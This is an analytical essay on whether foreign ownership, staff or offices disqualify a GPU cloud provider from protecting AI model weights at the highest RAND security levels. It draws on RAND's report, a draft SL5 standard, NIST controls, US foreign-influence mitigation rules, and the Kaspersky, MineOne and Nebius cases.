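# Whether foreign ties disqualify a commercial GPU cloud from protecting AI model weights against state attackers

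## The claim and the security levels behind it

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), puts the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but the stolen file may reveal it.

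Many AI developers keep and use their weights on rented machines. Some rent from hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Others rent from a GPU cloud, or neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips and data-centre capacity. Labs rent because training a leading model takes thousands of chips at once, a data centre takes years to site, power and build, and a lab whose needs jump from one model to the next may not want to own all that capacity. A GPU cloud with powered data centres and chips on order can provide a cluster sooner than the lab could build one.

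A foreign tie is an owner, employee, office or data centre that could give another state leverage over a GPU cloud provider. Examples include an investor in another country, founders from abroad, engineers of many nationalities, and data centres on several continents. The claim is that a provider with such ties can never protect model weights against state attackers, whatever else it does.

### How a host's people can reach a customer's weights

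Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary chip needs them unencrypted while it computes. During that time, they are in equipment that the host's staff install, repair and supervise.

Physical access is the most obvious route. Technicians replace failed parts, and cleaners, electricians and cooling engineers work in the same halls. RAND notes that a service worker's job need not involve the sensitive machine, because getting into the room is enough. A single visit can give an attacker lasting control, for instance through a USB cable with a hidden chip, which sells for about $180. States do seek this kind of access. According to a Yahoo News report cited by RAND, the planners of Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant with a USB device.

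Firmware, the low-level code that starts a server before any of the customer's software loads, is harder to inspect. The host usually installs and updates it, and a malicious change to it would sit below everything the customer can easily check. A breach at the hardware maker Gigabyte exposed firmware flaws that put millions of data-centre servers at risk.

The host's operators also use a separate management network to restart, reinstall and monitor servers remotely, without the customer's login. Companies are often careless with this kind of access. RAND's examples include hundreds of organisations, Tesla among them, that left administration consoles open to the internet with no password.

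Support tools are the last route. Help-desk staff and engineers need software that lets them look into a customer's environment, read its logs or reset its credentials. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Okta, which manages logins for other firms, through an outside vendor with access to its systems, and from there reached 366 companies. RAND's interviewees also described "break glass" access, emergency rights that let a few people in operations or legal departments bypass normal access controls. This worried RAND's researchers because some of these people are not technical and make easy targets.

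Model weights run to terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice than a stolen password. But an attacker who already has an encrypted copy needs only the key, which is tiny, so a technician who could never smuggle out the weights may still be worth recruiting.

All four routes are forms of privileged access, meaning the ability to change, inspect or physically touch the systems that hold the weights. A state that controls one person with such access can skip much of the hacking, and if it controls the owner, it may be able to choose that person.

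### Five levels, five attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It sorted attackers into five classes by their people, time, money and existing access, and defined a Security Level for each class. Each protective measure first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against.

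*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel about protecting research know-how, reprints the attacker definitions in full. It also gives the security levels for weights new names, WSL1 to WSL5, though the older labels remain in use.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
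| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders with fewer resources but real access | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

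The SL4 attacker has state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, and the most capable countries can each run more than a hundred operations of this size a year. Only a handful of targets ever face an SL5 attacker, so whether a lab needs SL5 depends partly on how much some government wants its model.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of that last attacker's target. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It uses RAND's figures of about 1,000 experts, with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. These experts also draw on access that their state has built up over decades, which may matter more than the money in a dispute about foreign ties. The acknowledgements include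 security chiefs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Fluidstack, a GPU cloud. So at least one GPU cloud helped shape the draft, but this isn't evidence that any GPU cloud could meet the standard.

RAND expects a provider at SL3 to withstand a disgruntled employee, so one that cannot stop a rogue technician falls short of SL3 whatever the technician's nationality. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Layers may not be independent if one owner appoints the guards, approves the firmware and employs the people who read the logs. An order to that owner could defeat several layers at once, which is a common-cause compromise, and eight layers on paper might amount to two or three.

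RAND presents its lists of measures as guidance and says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. There is no RAND certificate for SL4, so saying that a provider "meets" a level means judging that its defences would probably stop the attacker listed for that level in the table.

### The argument for disqualification

No named author seems to have argued in print that foreign ties always disqualify a GPU cloud. The argument is therefore a reconstruction, built to give the position its best chance:

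1. A provider at the top levels, SL4 and SL5, must stop states that use insiders and legal compulsion.
2. Foreign ties give states such channels into a provider.
3. No control closes those channels.
4. A provider without such ties is available, and it is safer.

Therefore foreign ties disqualify a provider from the top levels.

Most of the first premise comes from RAND's catalogue of attacks, which includes bribery, threats against an employee's family, agents trained by a service and sent in as job candidates, and investors who use their stake to push a company into a partnership that opens up its systems. RAND also notes that governments may compel suppliers by law or strike secret agreements with them. The premise even understates the problem, because RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign service working in secret. RAND warns that organisations will find weights significantly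 harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for such operations on their own soil. A data centre under such a government could implement every SL5 measure and still fall short of SL5.

The best historical case for the second premise is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned. Its weakened machines gave them access to the secrets of dozens of countries over many decades, so ownership can plainly give a state access to secrets. But a buyer who refused all American and German suppliers would still have accepted Crypto AG, because its only visible tie was to Switzerland, which seemed harmless.

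The premise also treats possible leverage as actual leverage. A state can use a foreign tie to get the weights only if it can pressure the person or firm at the other end, and that person or firm can reach the weights or direct someone who can. Foreign ties include a minority shareholder with no board seat and no say in hiring, and a salesman in another country with no login to the production systems, but neither obviously gives a state a way to get the weights.

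The argument is most likely to fail at its third premise. Thiergart and colleagues design for the case in which some defences have already failed. They keep the weights in a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the network that runs only approved code, and a physical cap on outbound bandwidth should prevent theft of the weights even if the other measures fail. They also call for two-person control, so that nobody performs a critical operation alone, and for chips that protect a model even when an attacker has taken over the host machine. If all of this worked, a bribed technician would have little chance of stealing the weights, whoever had bribed him.

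Thiergart and colleagues concede that commercial AI chips fall short of their requirements and that the chips' makers don't promise resistance to physical attacks. They also list as an open question whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. So nobody has shown premise 3 to be true or false. Defenders of the argument would need a reason to think these gaps are permanent, and unfinished engineering is not such a reason.

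RAND's experts disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states. If the second group is right, premise 3 is true, but that doesn't help the argument, because a provider with no foreign ties would also fail SL5.

People tend to leave the fourth premise unstated. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not currently achievable. Contributors to the RAND work later wrote for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against high-priority operations by the most capable states. On that account, there was no provider without foreign ties to switch to at SL5. The answer is less clear at SL4 and depends on the alternatives, since hyperscalers and AI labs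 also employ foreign nationals and operate abroad.

The word "safer" also needs care because, according to RAND, extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another. This partly supports disqualification, since excellent firmware security won't compensate for an owner whom a hostile state can command. But it applies equally to the replacement. A purely domestic provider with careless support staff and an exposed management network has different weaknesses, and a state attacker will exploit any it finds.

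### The strong claim, the weak claim and the word "foreign"

How much of this is needed to support the claim depends on how strong the claim is. The strong version is that any foreign tie, at any time, rules a provider out of SL4 and SL5. The weak version is that a tie is a risk to account for. A customer might do so by demanding extra controls or better evidence, or by keeping its most sensitive models elsewhere.

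The strong claim is universal, so its premises must hold for every tie. One provider whose only tie leads to nobody with privileged access, direct or indirect, is enough to refute it. The definitions of the security levels also make it harder to defend. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state services, and an SL5 system as one that could plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority ones. "Most" leaves room for some attacks to succeed, so a channel that stays slightly open is compatible with either level. The strong claim therefore has to show that foreign ties keep the channel open wide enough for the typical operation to get through. The weak claim needs far less, and it holds even if good controls close nearly everything, because the burden is then small.

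A flat ban might still be reasonable for a lab that cannot tell a harmless shareholder from a front. Influence is hard to measure, and Crypto AG's customers failed to detect it for decades. But this reason would not apply to a provider that could prove where its money and orders come from, and it does not show that a provider is insecure.

"Foreign" is also too broad a category. A Californian company is foreign to a lab in Paris. For a lab in California, a Norwegian pension fund and a firm subject to Chinese law are both foreign, yet hardly anyone worries about them equally. A foreign tie matters when the state behind it is an adversary, meaning that it has both a motive to take these particular weights and the means to try. The country's laws also matter. China, for example, requires people who discover unknown software flaws to report them to the state before they tell the maker, so an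 engineer there may have a legal duty that conflicts with the interests of his employer's customers.

A lab also can't simply exempt friendly countries. Western agencies owned Crypto AG, and an adversary can put pressure on someone who lives in an allied state. RAND's researchers note that a recruiter rarely needs to reveal which government he works for, and can pose as whoever the target would most like to help. An American technician who would never spy for Beijing might copy a file for someone he believes is a transparency campaigner.

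## What the security standards say about ownership and nationality

The written requirements for SL5 are in RAND's lists of measures and the draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues. Neither excludes a provider because of its owners' or employees' nationality. Both contain passages that a lab could turn into such a rule, and the finished SL5 Standard may include one. A GPU cloud could also fall short of SL5 because it could not stop the attackers, which is harder to check than whether it meets the written requirements.

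### RAND's measures for staff and hosts

RAND's measures for staff depend on what people do and what access they need, and none mentions citizenship or nationality. At SL3, the lab runs background checks on all employees and extensively screens anyone who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems every six months. It also lets at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests. At SL5, nobody may interact with the system alone, however senior they are.

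At SL4, RAND also recommends a programme for people with direct access to the weights that is commensurate with the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. The military programme presumably has strict eligibility rules, but a lab could adopt the features RAND mentions, which are employee monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies, without adopting those rules, including any on nationality.

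The measures for hosts are much stricter and apply to every host. At SL3, a lab that keeps weights in the cloud needs a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud, and machines that it shares with no other customer. The lab or a professional security firm, rather than the building's owner, should guard the data centre, which is awkward for any provider that owns its buildings. At SL4, the lab's hardware needs at least a room of its own. RAND suspects that standard cloud service cannot provide the isolation required at this level, though "a more boutique service" might. A GPU cloud that builds a cluster for one customer is arguably closer to such a service than a hyperscaler's ordinary product is.

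RAND also says that at SL4 third parties should never have access to the weights or to the protected setup that holds them. Taken literally, this excludes every commercial host's technicians, whether the host is Amazon or a foreign-owned provider. But RAND leaves room for a boutique cloud service, and somebody has to replace broken parts, so it more plausibly means that the host may supply the building, the power and perhaps the machines, while the lab controls the protected setup and decides who goes in. Under that reading, the host's foreign engineers are a problem only if the lab gives them access, and the lab should keep its American ones out too.

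RAND mentions ownership once, at SL4, where it recommends thoroughly vetting investors and others in positions of influence so that they cannot pressure the organisation into weakening its security. To help with this, it suggests the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's guidelines on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) over contractors, but notes that the agency wrote them for a different purpose.

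This measure covers the AI lab's own investors, but it also applies indirectly to the host. From SL3 upwards, any supplier whose employees, code or services could access sensitive material must have security commensurate with the lab's. A lab aiming for SL4 should therefore expect its GPU cloud to vet its own investors. If the vetting found that an investor was a front for a hostile intelligence service, the cloud would presumably have to remove that investor, or the lab would have to find another host. But the measure does not automatically disqualify foreign investors, and American investors go through the same vetting.

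RAND comes closest to barring foreign-owned providers at SL5. It recommends that labs use only hardware they have developed themselves or that highly reliable sources have vetted and recommended, and it suggests that the national security community could supply a short list of trusted providers. Whoever wrote the list could leave off every foreign-owned company, and RAND gives no criteria that would prevent this.

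SL5 also calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, some of the US government's most closely guarded material. People who handle it need security clearances, which governments generally reserve for their own citizens. If "equivalent" covers the clearances, RAND does have a nationality rule. I doubt it covers them, because the specifications RAND cites are for secure buildings and RAND says that labs don't need government accreditation. Similarly, at SL4, labs should match the controls in FedRAMP High, a federal baseline for cloud security, but don't need the certificate. Still, RAND tells labs to get the full SL5 specifications from the government, so the point isn't settled.

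*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 IFP essay by Nevo, who led the RAND study, describes what the US government should do to make SL5 possible. It does not propose a bar specific to foreign-owned companies. It calls for federal help with screening AI staff, lists of trusted suppliers, and oversight of foreign components, which assumes that some foreign components will remain in use. It also recommends that the government own full-scale SL5 data centres and run them with private partners, as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. This would prevent any private company, including Microsoft as well as a foreign-owned GPU cloud, from owning such a site.

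### The two NIST controls that raise the issue

The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is an overlay, a set of additions to a catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each control has a short text that sets the requirement and a discussion that explains it. The text often has blanks for the organisation to fill in. The SL5 Standard copies both parts word for word, then adds its own guidance and sometimes fills in the blanks. Citizenship, nationality and foreign ownership appear in the discussions copied from NIST, but the guidance that the SL5 Standard adds to those controls sets no bar based on any of them.

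Control SA-21, which covers the screening of outside developers, requires the developers of a system, component or service to hold appropriate access authorisations and meet any further criteria the organisation sets. In its discussion of the control, NIST gives clearances, background checks, citizenship and nationality as examples, and says an organisation may also examine who owns the developer and which outside parties could affect its work.

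In their own guidance, Thiergart and colleagues refer labs to NIST's supply-chain manual and ask them to place outside developers' staff in one of five private vetting tiers. They leave the space for further criteria blank, and under the draft's rules each lab fills it in to suit its circumstances. A lab could conform by writing "US citizens only" there, or by requiring ten years of verifiable work history and accepting engineers from anywhere.

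SA-21 may not cover much of what a GPU cloud does. It would apply to a provider that designs the cluster or writes its management software, but a technician who swaps failed chips isn't obviously a developer. The physical access rule is more relevant to technicians. Under it, anyone without the top private clearance, including vendors, needs a constant escort in areas that hold protected systems, regardless of nationality.

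Control SR-6 fits a host much better, since it covers suppliers and contractors of every kind. It requires the organisation to assess the risks from each one at intervals it chooses. NIST's discussion lists FOCI among the subjects of this review, along with the supplier's own security processes and its ability to check its subcontractors. The lab can do the review itself or hire an independent party, and either can use intelligence as well as public records.

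A lab following SR-6 should find out who owns its GPU cloud and what those owners can make it do. This counts against treating ownership as purely commercial. It also counts against automatically barring foreign-owned suppliers, because a lab that did so would have no need to review their foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI).

Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous assessment of all suppliers against consistent criteria, which makes it hard to justify a nationality test for GPU clouds alone. A lab that counts a foreign shareholder against its GPU cloud would have to apply the same test to its hyperscaler, its chip supplier and the firm that maintains the cooling. In the draft, they also ask labs to diversify their suppliers where feasible, so that an attacker who compromises one doesn't get everything. A ban on foreign ties would leave fewer suppliers to choose from, though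 for some components a lab could probably still find enough domestic ones.

### The open question about non-US citizens

Appendix A of the draft lists "Screening equivalency standards for non-US citizens and international offices" among its unresolved problems and offers no answer. In private vetting, candidates fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's background questionnaire, and the company checks it against sources it can lawfully use. For senior roles, the company also interviews the candidate and references. Vetting may be much harder when the candidate's schools, employers and court records are in another country.

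The question of how to make screening equivalent only makes sense if non-US citizens and foreign offices could have a place in an SL5 organisation. This is decent evidence that Thiergart and colleagues have not already decided to exclude them. They could still conclude that no adequate check exists for people from certain countries, which would amount to a bar on those people.

The appendix's other open question about personnel is whether the laws of California and Illinois allow the employee monitoring that Thiergart and colleagues want. A provider with only American staff in San Francisco would therefore have an unsolved personnel problem too.

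Thiergart and colleagues suggest that if private vetting proves too weak for SL5, whatever the candidate's nationality, labs may need classified contracts, information shared by the government or new legal powers. The choice could also settle the nationality question. Classified contracts would probably bring in the government's rules on clearances and FOCI, whereas shared information would help a lab check its staff without restricting whom it may hire.

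Just Security, an online forum on national security law, cites a report in The Information that US officials had suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models. Industry pushback kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026. That same month, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build security partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. The government could still impose a bar by law, and it would apply to the labs' own researchers, whatever the SL5 Standard required of their cloud hosts.

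### What the standard could inherit from the military

Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard covers only measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete standard on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's security tier for cloud services that handle information classified up to Secret. Impact Level 6 incorporates FedRAMP High and the control rules for US national security systems. The finished standard could therefore contain requirements from these sources, including requirements about people.

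If the SL5 Standard inherited, unchanged, a rule that only cleared US citizens may run the systems, as one might expect in a cloud built for military secrets, it would contain a real nationality bar. That bar would apply to people, though, and a GPU cloud with engineers from 40 countries could still try to staff its SL5 site with cleared Americans. The US government handles foreign ownership separately, through FOCI reviews and legal arrangements that limit an owner's control.

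The rule would also exclude many providers with no foreign ties. A company cannot issue government clearances to its staff, so an all-American provider would need the government's cooperation before anyone could work at the site. A lab in London or Paris would have to hand its most valuable systems to cleared Americans. A lab's foreign researchers would also lose access to any system under the rule, which might hurt the lab more than losing a particular host.

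Judging by their draft, Thiergart and colleagues don't intend to copy all of the military's rules. In their adaptation of the US intelligence community's building rules, their own top vetting tier "replaces government security clearances", and the company's security chief approves the site instead of the government. They also say that SL5 needs "most" of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which leaves room to drop some.

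An inherited citizenship rule might still survive unless someone removed it, because the draft defines an overlay as tailoring the underlying controls without replacing the base requirements. The switch to private clearances doesn't prove that the draft excludes such a rule. The only reason for the switch may be that companies can't grant government clearances. The draft also describes private vetting as an approximation of the government's programmes, and a faithful approximation could include the citizenship requirement. I still think unchanged inheritance is less likely, mainly because it would make the question in Appendix A largely pointless.

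### Which reading supports a bar

Any argument that the standards bar foreign staff has to treat SL5 as equivalent to the US rules for classified information. A lab that did so would count clearances as part of RAND's Top Secret equivalence, fill in the blank in SA-21 with a citizenship requirement, and assume that any citizenship rule in Impact Level 6 also applies to SL5. This would bar foreign staff from the protected systems, but it wouldn't disqualify a company for having foreign shareholders, because the standards treat ownership as something to review.

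The current documents support case-by-case assessment. A lab has to vet the people who get access, examine its host's owners under SR-6, and decide whether the findings are acceptable. A GPU cloud with a foreign parent could pass or fail that review. If a provider refused to name its owners, the lab would have good grounds to fail it, even if all of them turned out to be American.

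## Foreign owners and foreign corporate origin

Foreign ties to a GPU cloud can differ greatly in importance. A foreign company may control the provider outright, a foreign fund may hold a few per cent of the shares, or a foreign parent may have sold the business years ago. Sometimes the only tie is a founder who spent most of his career in a rival country.

Legal control is the foreign tie most useful to a state, because whoever controls the owner can choose the provider's managers. The US government's rule on contractors, *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a company as under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The power can run through a chain of parent companies, and it counts even if nobody has used it yet. It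 seems right to count unused power for GPU clouds too, since a patient state would wait to use it until there were weights worth stealing.

A minority stake may bring no control, and its size is a poor guide to influence. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia reported holding 9.3% of a class of shares in Nebius, a Dutch GPU cloud, according to Blarkad's *Nebius Group N.V*, a list of securities filings. That is too little to choose the directors. But Nebius warns in its *Form 20-F* (2025), an annual report to US regulators, that it depends on a limited number of suppliers, and Nvidia makes the chips it rents out. Nvidia would therefore have considerable influence even if it owned no shares. A foreign lender could have similar influence over a provider that relies on borrowed money. US officials treat such financial dependence as a separate problem from ownership, and can ask a contractor to end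 foreign loans, clear problem debts or reduce its income from abroad.

A past owner can't give orders, but it may have left behind equipment, software its engineers wrote, and staff who still talk to their old colleagues.

A state might pressure founders and managers who have old ties to it by threatening their relatives or seizing their property, as it might with any employee. The risk is much greater if a founder also has the deciding votes, because a state that can frighten the founder may gain the powers of an owner.

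### Why an owner can defeat several safeguards at once

Most safeguards against insiders assume that the rest of the company is honest. Two-person control works because the second technician will refuse to help the first or will report him, and logs work because somebody reads them and cares what they show. An owner can undermine both without touching a server. It can appoint a chief executive who hires a security chief, and the security chief can approve an unusual maintenance contract and tell the night shift to stop questioning it. The two technicians in the room then follow procedure without needing to know why it changed.

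A hypothetical example shows how much an owner's control over several defences could matter. RAND asks for four independent layers of defence at SL4. Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of failing against a given attack. If the layers are independent, all four fail together in 0.01% of attacks. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that a state gets the owner to switch off three of them. The last layer still fails 10% of the time, so the total chance of theft rises to about 0.2%, roughly twenty times what it was.

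Better layers don't help much after that. Halving every layer's failure rate would cut the original risk sixteenfold but only halve the risk that comes through the owner. Putting one more layer out of the owner's reach, so that an order could switch off only two, would cut the total risk about sevenfold. The 2% is invented, and nobody has good data on the real figure, which must vary enormously between owners. But the arithmetic shows why a lab should care who employs the guards. If the lab hires them itself, as RAND recommends from SL3 upward, the provider's owner can't replace them.

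An owner's power has limits in practice. Someone has to carry out its orders, and an instruction to copy a customer's weights would probably leak. Directors have legal duties to the company, and a listed company has other shareholders who may sue. An owner working for a state would therefore prefer orders that look like ordinary business, such as switching to a cheaper firmware supplier or cutting the monitoring budget. It is hard for outsiders to recognize such orders as hostile, and harder to prove it.

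### How the US clears foreign-owned defence contractors

The US government faces a similar problem with the companies that handle its secrets. Defence procurement rules contain no blanket restriction on foreign investment in contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractors and Efforts to Mitigate Foreign Influence* (2026). For classified work, the government examines each company and then decides how far to separate it from its foreign owner.

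The company first declares its foreign interests on a standard form. The responsible agency then weighs several factors together, including any record of espionage against US targets or of illegal technology transfers, how sensitive the information is, and the size of the foreign stake, up to the ultimate parent. It also considers whether a foreign government owns any of the company and what security agreements the US has with the countries involved.

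If the agency finds FOCI, the company is ineligible for classified access, even if nothing has gone wrong, until it has measures in place to address the FOCI. The agency can also conclude that no measure would be enough.

The measures for foreign ownership range from a signed promise to the near-total removal of the owner. *Mitigation Agreements*, a guide by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), sets out when each applies. A "cleared" person is someone the US government has approved for access to classified information.

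| Measure | The foreign owner's position | What changes at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Owns shares but can't name a director | The board certifies that it will keep the owner away from classified information and influential posts |
| Security control agreement | Can name a director but doesn't control the company | Cleared US citizens with no links to the owner join the board as outside directors |
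| Special security agreement | Effectively controls the company | Three outside directors sit beside one or two who represent the owner |
| Proxy agreement | Effectively controls the company | Three cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares |
| Voting trust | Effectively controls the company | Three cleared US citizens vote the shares and also take legal title to them |

Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner still has a voice in running the business. The company may therefore need a finding that access is consistent with the national interest before it can see the most sensitive material, which includes Top Secret information, codes and nuclear weapons data. The agency in charge of a category, such as the National Security Agency for codes, can deny the company access to it.

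A proxy agreement or a voting trust removes that restriction. The owner gives up nearly all its power, so the company can compete for any classified work. The owner's employees can't make routine business visits. The proxy holders must have had no previous involvement with the owner or the company, and the company must be able to survive as an independent business. The owner must still approve a few decisions, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of most of the assets. It could use these approval rights to pressure the company, but it can't use them to pick the security chief.

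This is fairly strong evidence against a flat ban on foreign owners. The US government will give Top Secret material to a wholly foreign-owned company if the owner gives up its voting rights. A lab that rejected every foreign-owned host would be stricter about ownership than the government is with its own secrets.

However, a lab can infer little from the existence of this system about an owner in China or Russia. The examples in DCSA's guide are a British shareholder who owns 10% and a Danish corporation that owns 25%, both from close US allies. The rule doesn't list acceptable countries, but its factors plainly favour owners from states that have security agreements with the US.

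It also depends on government powers. Officials vet the proxy holders, meet the company's oversight body at least once a year, and can end its access. A lab can copy the structure in a contract, with independent directors and a separate operating company, but it can't issue clearances. Changing who votes the shares also doesn't make the firmware trustworthy. If engineers at the foreign parent write the provider's control software, the proxy holders will have authority over a company that still installs the parent's code every week.

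### Two cases in which mitigation failed

That dependence on the parent's engineers was a large part of the US case against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the sale of its security software to Americans, for reasons given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024). Kaspersky's founder, majority owner and chief executive was a Russian living in Russia, and much of the company's software development took place there. Kaspersky did not dispute that Russian law obliged it to help the security service on request. Its software also ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, with access to everything on a customer's machine.

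Kaspersky offered to change its US staffing and operations. The Department replied that this would do little while employees abroad, including in Russia, could still access the systems. Data from North American users already went to servers in Switzerland, but that didn't satisfy the Department either. Kaspersky also pointed to its data security policies, but the Department found that the company's leaders could modify them "at will". Engineers could also bypass the policies by writing weaknesses into the source code. The case is an example of the common-cause problem, because one person at the top is subject to Russian orders and can change the rules for everyone below him.

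A GPU cloud with the same structure would deserve the same answer, because its firmware and management tools would run beneath the customer's software, much as Kaspersky's kernel-level code did. American technicians on site would offer little protection if Moscow could direct the people who wrote the updates.

But the ban depended on access as well as origin. The Department exempted Kaspersky's training, consulting and threat intelligence services where they were purely informational or educational, although they had the same owner, subject to the same law. It worried about products that gave Kaspersky a way into customers' machines. On that reasoning, a foreign-owned company that installs a lab's firmware is a greater concern than one that sells it an industry report.

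The decision also leaves some doubt about how much mitigation the government would accept. The Department objected that none of Kaspersky's technical measures was "completely effective", which is a tougher test than SL5, since SL5 allows for some attacks succeeding. The detailed assessment of Kaspersky's proposals is in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't judge whether a better offer might have worked. The ban was the first under the 2019 executive order on foreign technology suppliers, according to International Trade Insights (2024), and Kaspersky then began closing its US business.

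A month earlier, President Biden had ordered the owners of MineOne to sell a cryptocurrency mining site in Wyoming. According to his order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (2024), Chinese nationals ultimately held a majority of the company. The site was within a mile of a nuclear missile base and contained foreign-made equipment that could help with spying. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, can negotiate safeguards with a buyer, but it concluded that no agreement with MineOne would be effective and verifiable, as the law requires.

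MineOne wasn't a GPU cloud, and the worry was about its neighbour, not customers' data. Such orders are also rare, and this was only the eighth in the committee's history, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *President Biden Issues Order Requiring Chinese Owner to Divest Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024). But the government evidently thought that a sale alone might leave some of the risk in place. MineOne had 120 days to sell and 90 days to remove its equipment, and it also had to remove any improvements it had made to the site, including those underground. CFIUS could object to a buyer, and could consider whether that buyer had contractual, financial, family or employment links with MineOne.

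### Nebius after Yandex

Nebius has several of these ties. Until 2024 it was the Dutch parent of Yandex, the company behind Russia's main search engine. That year it sold the Russian business for about $5.4 billion and turned the rest into a GPU cloud with a few smaller ventures.

The sale included the search engine. Nebius kept the Dutch holding company and the Nasdaq listing, which dates from 2011. It also kept teams that work on self-driving cars, data labelling and online courses. At the time of its annual report, it owned 28% of ClickHouse, a database company that began as an internal project. Arkady Volozh, who co-founded Yandex, runs Nebius.

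In his letter to shareholders, Volozh writes that the self-driving team has rebuilt its entire technology and the data-labelling team has rebuilt its platform. On the cloud, he says that Nebius has been building new technology and hiring in new markets, which leaves open how much of the cloud's software derives from code written at Yandex.

At the end of 2024 Nebius had about 200 million Class A shares, which trade on Nasdaq, and 36 million Class B shares. It tells investors that the concentrated voting power of its founding shareholder, Volozh, limits their say over matters such as the election of directors. That concentration, along with anti-takeover provisions in the company's articles, would make it hard for a hostile fund to take over Nebius by buying shares on the open market. But a state that coerced Volozh might gain influence over who sits on the board, and the other shareholders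 would have trouble stopping it.

For years, the group's main business was in Russia, whose security service can compel companies to help it. The service could have recruited Yandex employees before the sale, and some of them may now work for Nebius. Other Nebius employees may have parents or property in Russia. Old code could contain weaknesses that someone in Moscow knows about. None of this is evidence that anything has happened, but an SL5 attacker plans over years and would have reason to use these advantages.

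Nebius answers that the group no longer has any operations or employees in Russia and earns no revenue there, but warns that "our legacy could create challenges for our operations". These statements carry some weight because a company that misleads investors in an annual report can face lawsuits and regulatory action. Volozh also points to the $700 million that investors including Accel, Nvidia and Orbis put into the company in December 2024, but he presents it as validation of the business idea. Those investors may not have checked who wrote the company's firmware.

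The comparison with Kaspersky favours Nebius. Kaspersky's main owner lived in Russia, a Russian company held the rights to its software, and Russian engineers in Russia wrote much of it. If Nebius has no staff or operations there, Russia can no longer compel it in the simplest way, by sending an order to an office in Moscow. The remaining risks are pressure on individuals and whatever the old business left in the code. Both are real, but a lab can investigate them and may be satisfied with what it finds.

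Drawing on the MineOne order, a lab could ask Nebius whether anyone with power over the cloud still has business, family or employment links with the people who bought the Russian operations. It could also ask for the history of the firmware and management software, and hire its own engineers to inspect the parts that came from Yandex. Nebius could replace any component whose origin it couldn't trace.

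The lab should insist on evidence that doesn't rely on the company's word. Nebius disclosed material weaknesses in its financial controls in the same annual report. These may have no bearing on security, but a lab that needs to trace money and ownership would want an independent check.

Under the US rules for contractors, an American subsidiary of Nebius would be under foreign control, so it would need a special security agreement, a proxy agreement or a voting trust before it could do classified work. Its Dutch parent is in an allied country, which would help, but the government might still insist on a proxy agreement because of Volozh's voting power and the company's Russian past. It might also refuse to let the subsidiary do classified work at all, though the rule doesn't automatically disqualify a company for that past.

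### American addresses and missing rules

Nebius lists CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda, all based in the US, among its main competitors. Choosing one of them wouldn't necessarily help a lab avoid foreign owners, because where a company is based doesn't determine who owns it. A Gulf sovereign wealth fund, for instance, could buy shares in a Californian cloud, lend it money or ask for a board seat. If the deal gave the fund power over managers, the Californian cloud would have a foreign tie that a Dutch competitor with scattered shareholders might lack.

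A lab that checked only where its supplier was incorporated would have missed the foreign ties in both of the 2024 cases. Kaspersky sold its software in the US through a Massachusetts corporation owned by a British company with its headquarters in Moscow. MineOne's buyers included two Delaware companies, along with a partnership and a parent company in the British Virgin Islands.

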